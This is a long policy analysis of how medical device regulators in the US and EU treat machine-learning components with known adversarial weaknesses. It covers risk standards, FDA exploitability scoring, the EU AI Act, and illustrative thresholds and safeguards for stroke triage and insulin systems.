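Current rules let a manufacturer sell a device with a known weakness that nobody can fix, provided the manufacturer has reduced the risk, judged the remaining risk acceptable and can defend that judgement to a regulator or notified body. The manufacturer chooses most of the criteria for that judgement. None of the main laws, standards or guidance documents appears to set a minimum level of resistance to attack.

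### Probability, severity and benefit

Manufacturers usually build their safety case on ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates the risk of each, and compares the estimates with criteria in its risk management plan. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer considers controls in a fixed order: a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms or human oversight, and finally warnings and training.

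The risk that remains after all this is called the residual risk. The manufacturer weighs it against the device's medical benefit and tells users about any significant residual risks.

ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Each company's top management defines a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and many companies use a grid that plots severity against probability. For example, a company might accept a fatal failure once in ten million uses but not once in ten thousand.

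The grid works well for a part that wears out, because a manufacturer can run a thousand pumps until they break and count the failures. Attacks have no natural rate to measure this way. If a device had analysed a million scans with no reported attack, and attacks were random faults, a statistician could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. But that bound holds only if the rate stays constant, faults are independent, and someone would notice a fault. An attacker can break all three conditions by waiting for years, then altering every scan in a hospital in one night, in ways that look like ordinary model errors.

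### What the machine learning supplement adds

ISO (2026) published a supplement on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June. It explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices with learned components and adds no requirements.

ISO's August 2025 draft of *Medical devices* advised manufacturers to estimate a risk of unknown probability from the severity of the possible harm alone. This is a strict rule for evasion attacks. An insulin controller would start with the highest risk rating, and protecting its wireless link wouldn't lower that rating, because it makes an attack harder without making an overdose less dangerous. Only a measure that limits the harm, such as a cap on the dose, would lower it. A manufacturer that wants credit for its security work therefore needs some other measure of likelihood.

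ISO (2026) separated the criteria for accepting a device, such as the share of strokes it must detect, from the criteria for accepting a risk in a second draft that went to a vote in February 2026. The committee wanted manufacturers to set the device criteria at the start of development, since test results might otherwise influence them. This is good advice for robustness too, because a company that attacks its model before choosing the pass mark will probably choose one that the model passes.

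*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, praises the published supplement's table of hazards, harms and possible controls. But it finds that the supplement rarely specifies how much of a problem is acceptable or how to measure it.

The supplement also excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF calls this boundary leaky, because these are also machine learning models and some devices combine covered and excluded models. A manufacturer worried about prompt injection has to work from ISO 14971 itself.

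### Exploitability in place of probability

The FDA's final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, starts from the position that no device can be completely secure. The FDA recommends a security risk assessment alongside the ordinary safety assessment, because nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data. The security assessment uses exploitability instead of likelihood, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability, given the access, skill and tools they would need.

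The manufacturer begins with a threat model covering the device and everything it connects to. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can change, block or repeat the data on it. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss evasion attacks just because its model sits behind a hospital firewall.

Next, the manufacturer scores each risk before and after adding safeguards. It gives the FDA the scoring method, the criteria for an acceptable score, and an explanation of how security risks feed into the safety assessment. It can either assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a lower score that will hold for the device's whole life. Justifying a lower score is difficult for a machine learning model, because the FDA expects vulnerabilities to become easier to exploit over time. If a hired tester can fool the model today, a less skilled attacker may be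 able to do so in five years.

A manufacturer also has to account for vulnerabilities it knows about but can't fully remove. The FDA wants it to treat them as reasonably foreseeable risks and look for further controls. If necessary, the manufacturer can transfer some of the risk to users, but only after giving them all the relevant information and considering whether they can manage it. A hospital could reasonably agree to keep its software up to date, but not to check every scan for alterations too faint to see.

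The amount of security evidence a device needs depends on its cybersecurity risk and isn't fixed by its class. In the FDA's example, a thermometer that connects to nothing needs few security controls, while one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs many more. This partly makes up for the device risk classes, which don't account for how easily a weakness can be exploited.

Exploitability is still a matter of judgement, and the score depends heavily on what the manufacturer assumes an attacker knows. A manufacturer that assumes its model's weights will stay secret can give a low score in good faith. If someone later leaks the weights or builds a good enough substitute model, that score will turn out to have been too low from the start.

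### When a rare error becomes a reliable one

When manufacturers apply to sell a device, they also send the FDA a list of unresolved anomalies, which are software faults that remain in the product. The FDA suggests checking these for security implications. In its example, a manufacturer might accept a fault because clinicians trigger it only rarely and by accident, but an attacker could find a way to trigger it continuously.

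The same reasoning applies to a learned component. A model that misreads one scan in ten looks acceptable if the errors are random, but much less acceptable if someone can choose which scans it misreads.

Adversarial vulnerability seems to count as an anomaly, though a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't because the code runs as intended. The FDA recommends checking anomalies against the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, whose entry 1039 covers recognition systems that handle adversarial changes to their inputs badly. The vulnerability belongs in the threat model even if it isn't on the anomaly list.

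### Duties after the device goes on sale

The FDA's guidance is only a recommendation, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act) is binding. Since 29 March 2023, it has applied to new applications for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The manufacturer must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and must provide updates for two kinds of vulnerability:

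- Known unacceptable vulnerabilities, which it must address on a regular cycle that it can justify.
- Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, which it must address as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

Congress evidently had ordinary software flaws in mind, but a manufacturer can address a vulnerability without removing it. For example, an update could check where the data came from or switch off automatic dosing. It is harder to say when the duty begins, because the section doesn't define "unacceptable". A manufacturer that has judged the weakness acceptable could argue that the weakness belongs to neither category.

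The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) defines a risk as controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if inadequate safeguards leave that remaining risk unacceptable. The manufacturer decides which applies by considering how easily the weakness can be exploited together with how severe the harm could be.

The FDA expects quick action if the risk is uncontrolled. A manufacturer can avoid some formal reporting if it tells customers within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability and distributes a fix within 60. This applies only if the manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the vulnerability and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats. The fix has to make the risk acceptable but doesn't have to remove the vulnerability.

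An adversarial vulnerability could stay controlled for years, then become uncontrolled when someone publishes an easier attack, even though the device hasn't changed. A manufacturer that never updated its pre-sale risk assessment would miss this. The measures the FDA asks manufacturers to track would give little warning, because they cover the share of vulnerabilities patched and the time each patch took. A weakness with no patch would either count as unpatched indefinitely or be left out of those figures.

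### Guidance written for AI devices

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It covers threats including model evasion, data poisoning and model theft (National Law Review, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, 2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

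Manufacturers can also use AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in the report, including poisoning, evasion, tampering with a model's outputs, and compromised software libraries.

The FDA's recognition of CR515 took effect on 19 February 2026. Arnett explains in *24×7 Magazine* that recognition lets manufacturers declare that they have followed a document, but doesn't require them to follow it. In practice, the difference between recognition and a requirement may be small. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed, has seen FDA reviewers copy text from recognised standards into letters telling manufacturers what their applications lack.

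Henry also criticises the report. AAMI publishes consensus reports faster than full standards and with a lower bar for approval, and he finds it unclear how CR515 fits into manufacturers' existing development processes. Two companies could both claim to have considered evasion attacks after doing very different amounts of work. He suggests that hospitals ask manufacturers which threats they modelled, what they assumed about incoming data, and what happens if an update changes the model's behaviour.

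Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, such as those about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. Reviewers have also questioned makers of products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. This is one firm's impression, unsupported by a count, and its examples don't include evasion. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that reviewers now ask about learned components, but weak evidence that they ask how a model performs under attack.

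The same article lists recommended safeguards, including adversarial training, checks on incoming data, and digital fingerprints that reveal changes to training data. A manufacturer that decides against adversarial training should be able to show the FDA how much it would have reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What does the EU AI Act mean by "appropriate"?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate". The article won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it may never apply to them directly if the EU adopts the Commission's proposed changes to device law.

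Lawyers have to interpret how much protection the EU AI Act requires, because it words the requirement differently for different threats. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and considers this reasonable because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over attackers.

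They also argue that "appropriate" can't mean complete protection, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. The Act itself permits acceptable residual risk, and it requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art. On this reading, a manufacturer can lawfully sell a device with an unresolved adversarial vulnerability.

The Act can also be read as more demanding. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't strictly binding, describes resistance to attempts to alter a system's performance as part of "technical robustness". If evasion attacks count as a robustness problem, the manufacturer may have to make the model as resilient as possible. Nolte and colleagues consider the recital a leftover from earlier ethics guidelines, and the final article puts adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity. Their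 reading is therefore better, although no court seems to have ruled on it.

Their argument about control is less convincing for learned components. A manufacturer can't control who attacks its device, but it does choose the model, the training data and the defences, and these largely determine how well an attack works.

Another gap in the wording is that the duty on attacks refers to unauthorised third parties, but some people with a motive to fool a medical model are authorised to use it. For example, an eye doctor might put a pattern on the camera lens to defraud an insurer. A manufacturer could argue that the duty does not cover this, but relying on that argument would be unwise because the same article names adversarial examples.

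Nolte and colleagues suggest identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities by imagining the model replaced with hand-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. An ECG ripple that fools only a neural network meets this criterion. A false glucose reading doesn't, because a rule-based pump would also act on it. The manufacturer would therefore deal with it under the general duty to resist attacks.

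The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and a manufacturer that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but Nolte and colleagues expected them to take a few years. They want the standards to specify which accuracy measure to use, since a model can look more robust on one measure than on another.

### One stroke triage tool under both systems

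A hypothetical tool looks for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts a specialist. As in the previous section's example, it normally misses 10% of strokes but misses 90% when an attacker has altered the scan. The manufacturer found this evasion weakness in its own tests and can't fix it.

In the US, the manufacturer scores each route by which an altered scan could reach the model. Severity is the same for every route, because delayed stroke treatment can cause death or permanent disability. The exploitability scores here are only illustrative.

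| Route | Exploitability before | Safeguard | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | High | The scanner signs each scan digitally, and the tool rejects any scan that has changed | Low |
| Scanner's own computer | Medium | Restricted access and a log of changes | Low to medium |
| Manufacturer's cloud service | Medium | Two people must approve any change | Low |

The model is as easy to fool as before, but fewer people can reach it. The first safeguard works only if the hospital's scanner can sign scans, and an old scanner may not be able to. When the tool rejects a scan, it sends the scan to a radiologist so that a failed signature doesn't delay the patient further.

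The manufacturer then weighs the residual risk against the benefit. Suppose an alert brings treatment forward by 30 minutes, but a patient whose stroke is missed waits 20 minutes longer than before the hospital bought the tool, because staff now read flagged scans first. If the tool misses 10% of strokes, stroke patients are treated 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25 minutes sooner on average. The average gain falls to zero only if the tool misses 60% of strokes, which would require attackers to alter 62.5% of all stroke scans.

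On these figures, the tool's average benefit easily outweighs its average risk. Such a comparison is flawed partly because it gives almost no weight to a single patient whom someone has chosen to harm. ISO 14971 partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to reduce unacceptable risks before using the device's benefit to justify those that remain.

The FDA would probably review the tool, including its security evidence, through the 510(k) process. But if the older product used for comparison has the same weakness, the comparison alone gives the FDA little reason to refuse the new tool.

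Suppose two years later a researcher publishes a single alteration that fools the tool on most scans, and someone else finds a way to forge the scanner's signatures. The manufacturer would have to score the hospital network as highly exploitable again, and the risk would probably become uncontrolled. The manufacturer couldn't repair the model within 60 days, but it might repair the signatures and, until then, tell hospitals to read every scan promptly.

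In the EU, the tool would probably fall in class IIb, so a notified body would examine the manufacturer's evidence. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must also develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security.

The notified body might ask why the manufacturer hasn't used adversarial training. Suppose this would cut misses under attack from 90% to 50% but raise ordinary misses from 10% to 15%. If attackers alter a share a of stroke scans, the two versions miss the same number when

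0.10 + 0.80a = 0.15 + 0.35a

which gives a = 0.11. Adversarial training would prevent missed strokes overall only if attackers altered more than about one stroke scan in nine. Nobody knows the real share, but without a single confirmed attack on a clinical model, it is hard to argue that it is anywhere near that high. The manufacturer has a good case for keeping the original model and spending its effort on protecting the scans.

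If Article 15 applied, the same calculation would help show that the level of cybersecurity was appropriate. It would help less if the Act required the model to be as resilient as possible, although the manufacturer could still point out that the Act also requires accuracy. Article 13 would require the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer had tested and that users could expect. A hospital could then at least see that the tool misses 90% of strokes on altered scans, if the manufacturer had chosen to measure robustness that way.

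Both systems would probably allow the sale, and both would rely mainly on the manufacturer's own account of who could attack the tool and how.

### Should manufacturers choose the number?

No regulator has required a minimum robust accuracy or certified radius, and there are good reasons for this. The right minimum depends on the use, since the same weakness matters far more in an insulin controller than in a tool that sorts routine scans. The measured figure also depends on the test, as it did for the chest X-ray models. A requirement based on a fixed limit on the change to each pixel would also encourage manufacturers to defend against that one attack, perhaps reducing ordinary accuracy, while leaving the model vulnerable to a pasted patch or a false reading.

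A manufacturer that sets its own threshold also chooses the attacks, runs the tests and profits from the sale. Hospitals can't compare two products if each company has measured something different. Tramèr and colleagues found that even honest developers tend to overestimate their defences. NSF warns that a neatly formatted risk file that cites the ISO supplement at every clause may still fail serious scrutiny.

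Letting manufacturers set the pass mark is easier to justify than letting them choose the test. A regulator could specify the attacks and require someone independent to run them and publish the results, while still letting the acceptable score vary with the device's use. The AI Act takes a small step in this direction by telling the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a manufacturer can meet its obligations with a number that no outsider can check.

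## How could each risk class set its own threshold?

Regulators could tie the acceptability threshold to a device's risk class in at least four ways. The most workable is probably to assume that an attacker has fooled the model, then ask how much harm the rest of the device and its users would fail to prevent. Robustness tests and scores for the clinical process can support that judgement, but neither makes a good threshold by itself.

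- A class ban would keep learned components out of every device above a chosen class. Industrial safety standards offer precedents, but nobody seems to have argued for such a ban on medical devices.
- An assumed-failure test would take a successful attack for granted and judge the harm that remains after safeguards. Existing standards contain pieces of this test, but nobody seems to have turned them into a threshold for each class. That version is a construction for comparison.
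- A robustness minimum would require a robust accuracy or certified radius that rises with class. Gerhart and Iyangar want regulators to make adversarial robustness testing mandatory, though they propose no pass marks and no link to class.
- Process scoring would rate the severity, frequency and detectability of each failure in the whole clinical process. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, argue for this method, which doesn't need a measurement of robustness.

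### Barring learned components above a class

A class ban is simple to apply, because nobody has to measure robustness or guess who might attack. The usual precedent is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in factories. It grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (least demanding) to 4 (most demanding). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously forbidden in industry.

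"Forbidden" looks too strong, because "not recommended" in IEC 61508 still allows an engineer to use a technique and justify the choice. The entry, which is under review, also seems to cover something narrower than AI in general. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, lists it as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". India adopted that report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the same report, some other international standards explicitly forbid AI.

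The European railway software standard has a comparable entry, which neither recommends nor discourages machine learning at the lowest integrity level. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would add examples of uses in non-safety-critical areas.

Medical device classes are a poor basis for deciding where to ban learned models, because a class applies to the whole device, whatever its learned component does. A ban above US class II would keep a learned dosing model out of a complete insulin system reviewed like the MiniMed 670G, but would allow the same model in dosing software reviewed like Control-IQ. A ban in EU class III could exclude a learned component that only predicts when a defibrillator's battery will run out.

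Even a well-targeted ban can harm patients. In the previous section's hypothetical figures, the stroke triage tool brought treatment forward by 25 minutes on average. If a notified body read the rules strictly and put the tool in class III, a ban would delay treatment by those 25 minutes to prevent a kind of attack that nobody has confirmed in practice. The ban also wouldn't protect a rule-based pump from false readings.

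The case for barring a learned component from a particular function is stronger when its wrong output would kill someone and nothing else could prevent the death. But a regulator can identify those functions only by working out what would happen if the model failed.

### Assuming that the attack succeeds

The assumed-failure test sets the probability of a wrong output to 1. It also lets the attacker choose the output, so the manufacturer has to consider the worst one and not a typical error:

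P(harm) = the maximum, over every output the model can give, of P(harm, given that output and the remaining safeguards)

The manufacturer lists the model's possible outputs and works out who or what would act on each. It ignores any safeguard that the same attack would disable, then compares the worst remaining harm with a limit.

Parts of existing guidance suggest a similar approach. The draft ISO supplement on machine learning advised manufacturers to use severity alone when they can't estimate a probability. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends supervision functions, which take over when they detect a safety problem. It also advises engineers to evaluate an attack's net effect on safety before deciding how much protection to add. Similarly, Mercolli and colleagues say hospitals have to assume the worst possible risk if a vendor won't share its risk assessment.

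TR 5469 also allows engineers to omit protection in some cases if the only people an attack could harm are those who could carry it out. This might apply to someone who alters a photograph of their own skin before sending it to an app, unless an insurer pays claims based on the result and could therefore be harmed too.

A big advantage of this test is that its result remains valid when a researcher publishes a stronger attack. A reviewer can also check much of the argument without the model's weights. However, a manufacturer can't improve its result by making the model harder to fool or the data harder to reach. A device with no network connection gets the same result as one that sends every reading through a cloud server, so regulators would still need separate rules on security.

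The test can also be too strict. If attacks are very unlikely and a device saves many lives, a hospital may have good reason to use it even though an attack would cause serious harm. The test could allow for this by comparing the outcome with ordinary care without the device, instead of requiring that a fooled model do no harm.

### Requiring a minimum robustness score

Gerhart and Iyangar argue that accuracy alone is no longer enough, and that regulators should treat robustness as a main measure of a medical model. They also want standard benchmarks and a certification process. Their experiments used only skin images, so the results can't show what score a stroke tool or an insulin controller should reach.

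Suppose a regulator required a robust accuracy of 50% in EU class IIa, 70% in class IIb and 90% in class III, against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench reaches about 60% at that limit. If medical models did no better, the rule would effectively ban them from the top two classes. Manufacturers that tried to meet it would probably have to give up some accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss would be largest for patients who depend on the most dangerous functions.

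A pass mark for each input also means very different things for different devices. A stroke tool may see a patient's scan once, whereas a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day. If an attacker could fool the model on 1% of readings, and the readings were independent, the chance of at least one vulnerable reading in a day would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ = 94%

Consecutive glucose readings aren't independent, and one wrong dose may do little harm. Even so, the calculation shows why 99% robust accuracy could be impressive for a scanner but inadequate for a device that runs all day.

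If the required certified radius rises with risk class, the strictest requirement could make a model miss early signs of illness. As the earlier lesion example showed, a large enough radius includes changes caused by real disease.

Any minimum also depends on an agreed definition of the attacker. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) considers white-box attacks unlikely on commercial medical products because vendors disclose so little, but inputs altered to fool a substitute model can still fool the product. A regulator that tested only for attackers without access to the weights could therefore set the bar too low.

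Mandatory independent testing without a pass mark, discussed in the previous section, is easier to defend, but it would still need common definitions. For example, Gerhart and Iyangar describe one defence as preserving 89% of the model's original accuracy and also as reducing accuracy by only 3%. Both figures can be right if 89% is the model's accuracy with the defence, but not if it is the share of the original accuracy that remained.

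### Why a random-failure rate misleads

Some researchers would replace worst-case tests with a measure of how often a model fails under random changes. Suppose a model gets an image wrong after 1 in every 10,000 small random changes. That looks safe if the changes come from ordinary interference. But if an attacker can try 10,000 independent changes on the same image, the probability of finding at least one failure is

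1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

An attacker who gets 30,000 tries has a 95% chance of fooling the model at least once. A limit of 100 tries would cut that chance to 1%, but an attacker with a good substitute model could search for a working input there and use only one try on the real device.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose a measure of this kind. For an image x with correct label y, they define its probabilistic robustness as

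R(x, g) = P(the model answers y for x + d)

where d is a random change no larger than g. The result depends on which changes the tester considers likely. The model in the example above has R = 0.9999 for that image. An average over many images could hide much weaker ones, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 overall might come from a rate of 1 in 100 on one image in every hundred.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their measure, probabilistic robustness, may represent real medical use better than worst-case tests do, and that it acknowledges the remaining risk. They tested two networks on a public collection of bowel tissue images with nine possible labels. One network classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Probabilistic robustness was about 40% for both networks under simulated motion blur, and ranged from about 63% to 77% under two kinds of brightness change. The network that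 was more accurate on unaltered images wasn't consistently more robust.

These results are a good reason to test medical models on blur and poor lighting. The researchers cite potential attacks as one reason for their work, but every change in the experiment imitated a natural fault, so the results don't show how models would perform under attack.

An attacker usually doesn't need to search at random. In the first section's worked example, a random change would flip the answer only if its effect were more than 100 times the typical size, so probabilistic robustness would be indistinguishable from 100%. But a deliberate change of the same size per pixel flipped the answer at the first attempt.

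Probabilistic robustness is a useful measure of how well a device resists ordinary faults, but a regulator shouldn't accept it as proof that the device can withstand attack.

### Scoring the whole clinical process

Process scoring avoids the problem of measuring robustness by looking at everything that happens between the scan and the treatment. The method that Mercolli and colleagues recommend comes from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which developed it for radiotherapy. Staff first map the steps of the process and list how each could fail. They then give every failure three scores from 1 to 10:

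- Occurrence (O) runs from less than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%.
- Severity (S) runs from no effect to catastrophe.
- Lack of detectability (D) is highest for failures that staff would often miss.

Multiplying the scores for occurrence (O), severity (S) and difficulty of detection (D) gives the risk priority number, RPN = O × S × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Staff add safeguards where the RPN is high and score the process again, repeating this until they consider the risk acceptable.

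Mercolli and colleagues apply this to an AI system that looks for tumours on scans, with doctors deciding on treatment. They assign errors from a non-robust model O = 3, S = 8 and D = 10, which gives an RPN of 240. Hardware failure has an RPN of only 5. In their fault tree, which shows how failures combine, a wrong prescription requires both a wrong output from the model and a doctor who fails to notice it, so better checks by doctors can compensate for an unreliable model. If those checks lowered D to 2, the RPN would fall to 48.

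The occurrence score is the weak point. Mercolli and colleagues chose 3, assuming nobody would attack the system. On the task group's scale, a 3 means roughly one failure in 2,000 cases, which seems low even for ordinary errors. The three classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues trained misclassified between 5% and 12% of unaltered images, which would give O = 10 and an RPN of 800.

Treating attacks as a separate failure doesn't solve this. A team scoring an attack on an automatic insulin system might choose O = 1 because nobody has confirmed such an attack, S = 10 because an overdose can kill, and D = 10 because no one checks each dose. The RPN would be 100, less than half the figure for a tumour detector whose output a doctor reviews. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful and acknowledge that the scores are subjective.

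There are other ways to combine the scores. *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* describes German recommendations that apply the RPN alongside a risk matrix and a third method called action priority. But these recommendations address unintentional radiation exposure, so a different formula wouldn't by itself account for someone who causes a failure on purpose.

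Mercolli and colleagues claim that a clinic can always fit a model into its workflow by adapting the other steps, regardless of how robust the model is. This is convincing when a doctor has time to check the result. They say the method would also work for AI that acts directly on a patient, if safeguards reduce severity and lack of detectability to acceptable levels. Some devices may have no such safeguards, and the method should lead the clinic to reject them.

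They also let users give a certified device a low occurrence score. That is hard to justify for attacks, because certification doesn't require any particular robust accuracy. But process scoring still helps find steps where a wrong output could go unnoticed. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* explains that in radiotherapy, too, it complements technical checks of the machine and doesn't replace them.

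### Grading how a device uses AI

TR 5469 suggests a more precise way to divide devices than risk class alone. It separately grades AI's role in a safety system and how well engineers can assure the technology. The medical examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible medical example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions inside the safety system | A model that decides when to stop an insulin pump |
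| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making automatic decisions | A model that reports a worn sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool that suggests alarm settings before sale |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A dosing model behind a hand-written dose limit |
| D | Can't affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A sleep report that runs in isolation on the same device |

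The technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify enough of these to reduce the risk as far as necessary. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III. TR 5469 offers no accepted route for class III technology at levels A1 to C, which leaves only level D.

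Setting a threshold for each risk class works like a ban that depends on what the learned component does. If one device contains a model that decides when to stop a pump and another that estimates sleep, one could be banned and the other allowed. Separating a model from the safety function can also change its risk class, even if the model itself stays the same.

The scheme doesn't settle whether a model with an unresolved adversarial vulnerability belongs in class II or III. A dosing model might reasonably be in class II if a strong, separate dose limit provides the necessary protection. Class II would be harder to justify if the same model also made the final decision to stop the pump. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems, so two assessors could easily disagree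 about the class.

TR 5469 gives guidance, not requirements, but ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as a set of requirements for use with existing safety standards. According to BSI, the UK standards body, the series will discuss in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

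### An illustrative threshold for each class

A regulator could combine the better parts of these approaches by setting the same limit on harm for every class and requiring stronger proof for higher classes. The limit might be that a fooled model must not cause death or irreversible injury that ordinary care without the device would have prevented. The table illustrates the proof a regulator could require for each EU class, though no regulator or standards body has proposed this scheme.

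| EU class | Proof that a fooled model stays within the limit | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|
| I | A written explanation | Ordinary accuracy only |
| IIa | An analysis of each possible wrong output, including who would notice it and when | Random faults and a fixed set of standard attacks |
| IIb | A simulation in which testers choose the model's outputs and staff respond as usual | The same, plus attacks by independent testers who know the defences |
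| III | The same simulation, plus a safeguard that works without the model or its input data | The same, repeated after every model update |

Manufacturers would publish the results of robustness tests, but the tests would have no pass mark. A good robustness score couldn't make up for exceeding the limit on harm.

The class IIb stroke triage tool from the previous section would fail in its original form, because a patient whose stroke it missed waited 20 minutes longer than they would have without it. Suppose the manufacturer now requires a second radiologist to read unflagged scans. In the simulation, testers make the tool flag none of the strokes, and those patients are still treated as quickly as they were without it.

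The tool would then pass. If attackers altered every scan and the tool missed 90% of strokes, the original arrangement would delay treatment by 15 minutes on average (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 20 = −15), while the new arrangement would speed it up by 3 minutes. Testers would also have to make the tool flag every scan, to check that the false alarms didn't delay anyone's treatment.

This scheme is weak because it depends on the hospital. The same tool would fail in a hospital that couldn't afford the second radiologist, so the regulator would have to require a second radiologist as a condition of the device's intended use.

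Suppose a class III closed-loop insulin system uses a learned model to choose each dose, up to 4 units, and a hand-written rule to stop the pump when glucose is low. Testers get the model to order the maximum dose at night for a patient whose glucose is 120 mg/dL. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 50 mg/dL, 4 units are enough to lower it by about 200 mg/dL, which could kill the patient during sleep.

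The stop rule wouldn't reliably prevent this. It uses the same sensor as the model, so a false high reading could fool both. Stopping the pump also doesn't remove insulin already in the body. The system would fail even if its model had a robust accuracy of 95%.

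## What safeguards can limit the harm a fooled model does?

A manufacturer could make the insulin system from the previous section much safer without changing its model. The most useful safeguards compare the glucose reading with evidence from a source the attacker hasn't reached, and hold back large doses until the two agree. A backup controller or a dose limit offers less protection by itself, because it usually relies on the same reading as the model. Clinicians can also catch errors, but only if they have time, trustworthy evidence and a chance to form their own opinion first.

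### Do insulin systems on sale use learned controllers?

Closed-loop insulin systems on sale are mostly hybrids, which adjust insulin automatically but need the user to announce meals. This was still true in October 2026, according to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. *Closed-loop therapy* explains that these systems change the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, usually by one of three conventional methods:

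- Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the body to forecast glucose, then picks the dose most likely to keep it near the target.
- Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control reacts to how far glucose is from the target, how much error has built up and how fast glucose is changing.
- Fuzzy logic turns a doctor's reasoning into a set of rules.

In June 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* stated that none of the automated insulin delivery systems then on the market used machine learning. That still seems to be true. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes learned controllers as a new direction that needs safety validation and long-term clinical evidence.

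Product descriptions can leave it unclear whether a device uses machine learning. In March 2026, MiniMed (2026) announced US clearance of a pump with an "adaptive algorithm", but a hand-written formula can also adapt to a patient's recent needs. Some researchers count any adaptive algorithm as AI, and a few marketed systems might qualify under that definition.

Learned models already advise on doses. The FDA authorised one such product, d-Nav, in 2019. But a learned model that commands a pump directly, like the one in the previous section's example, is still a research system.

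### A real sensor and a simulated patient

False readings can mislead conventional controllers too. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, using a test rig that connected a commercial glucose sensor to a simulated patient. Pumps mixed a glucose solution with a salt solution to match the simulated patient's glucose, which the rig updated once a minute. The sensor measured the mixture and sent its readings through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source controller that calculates doses from fixed equations. Each dose then changed the simulated patient's glucose.

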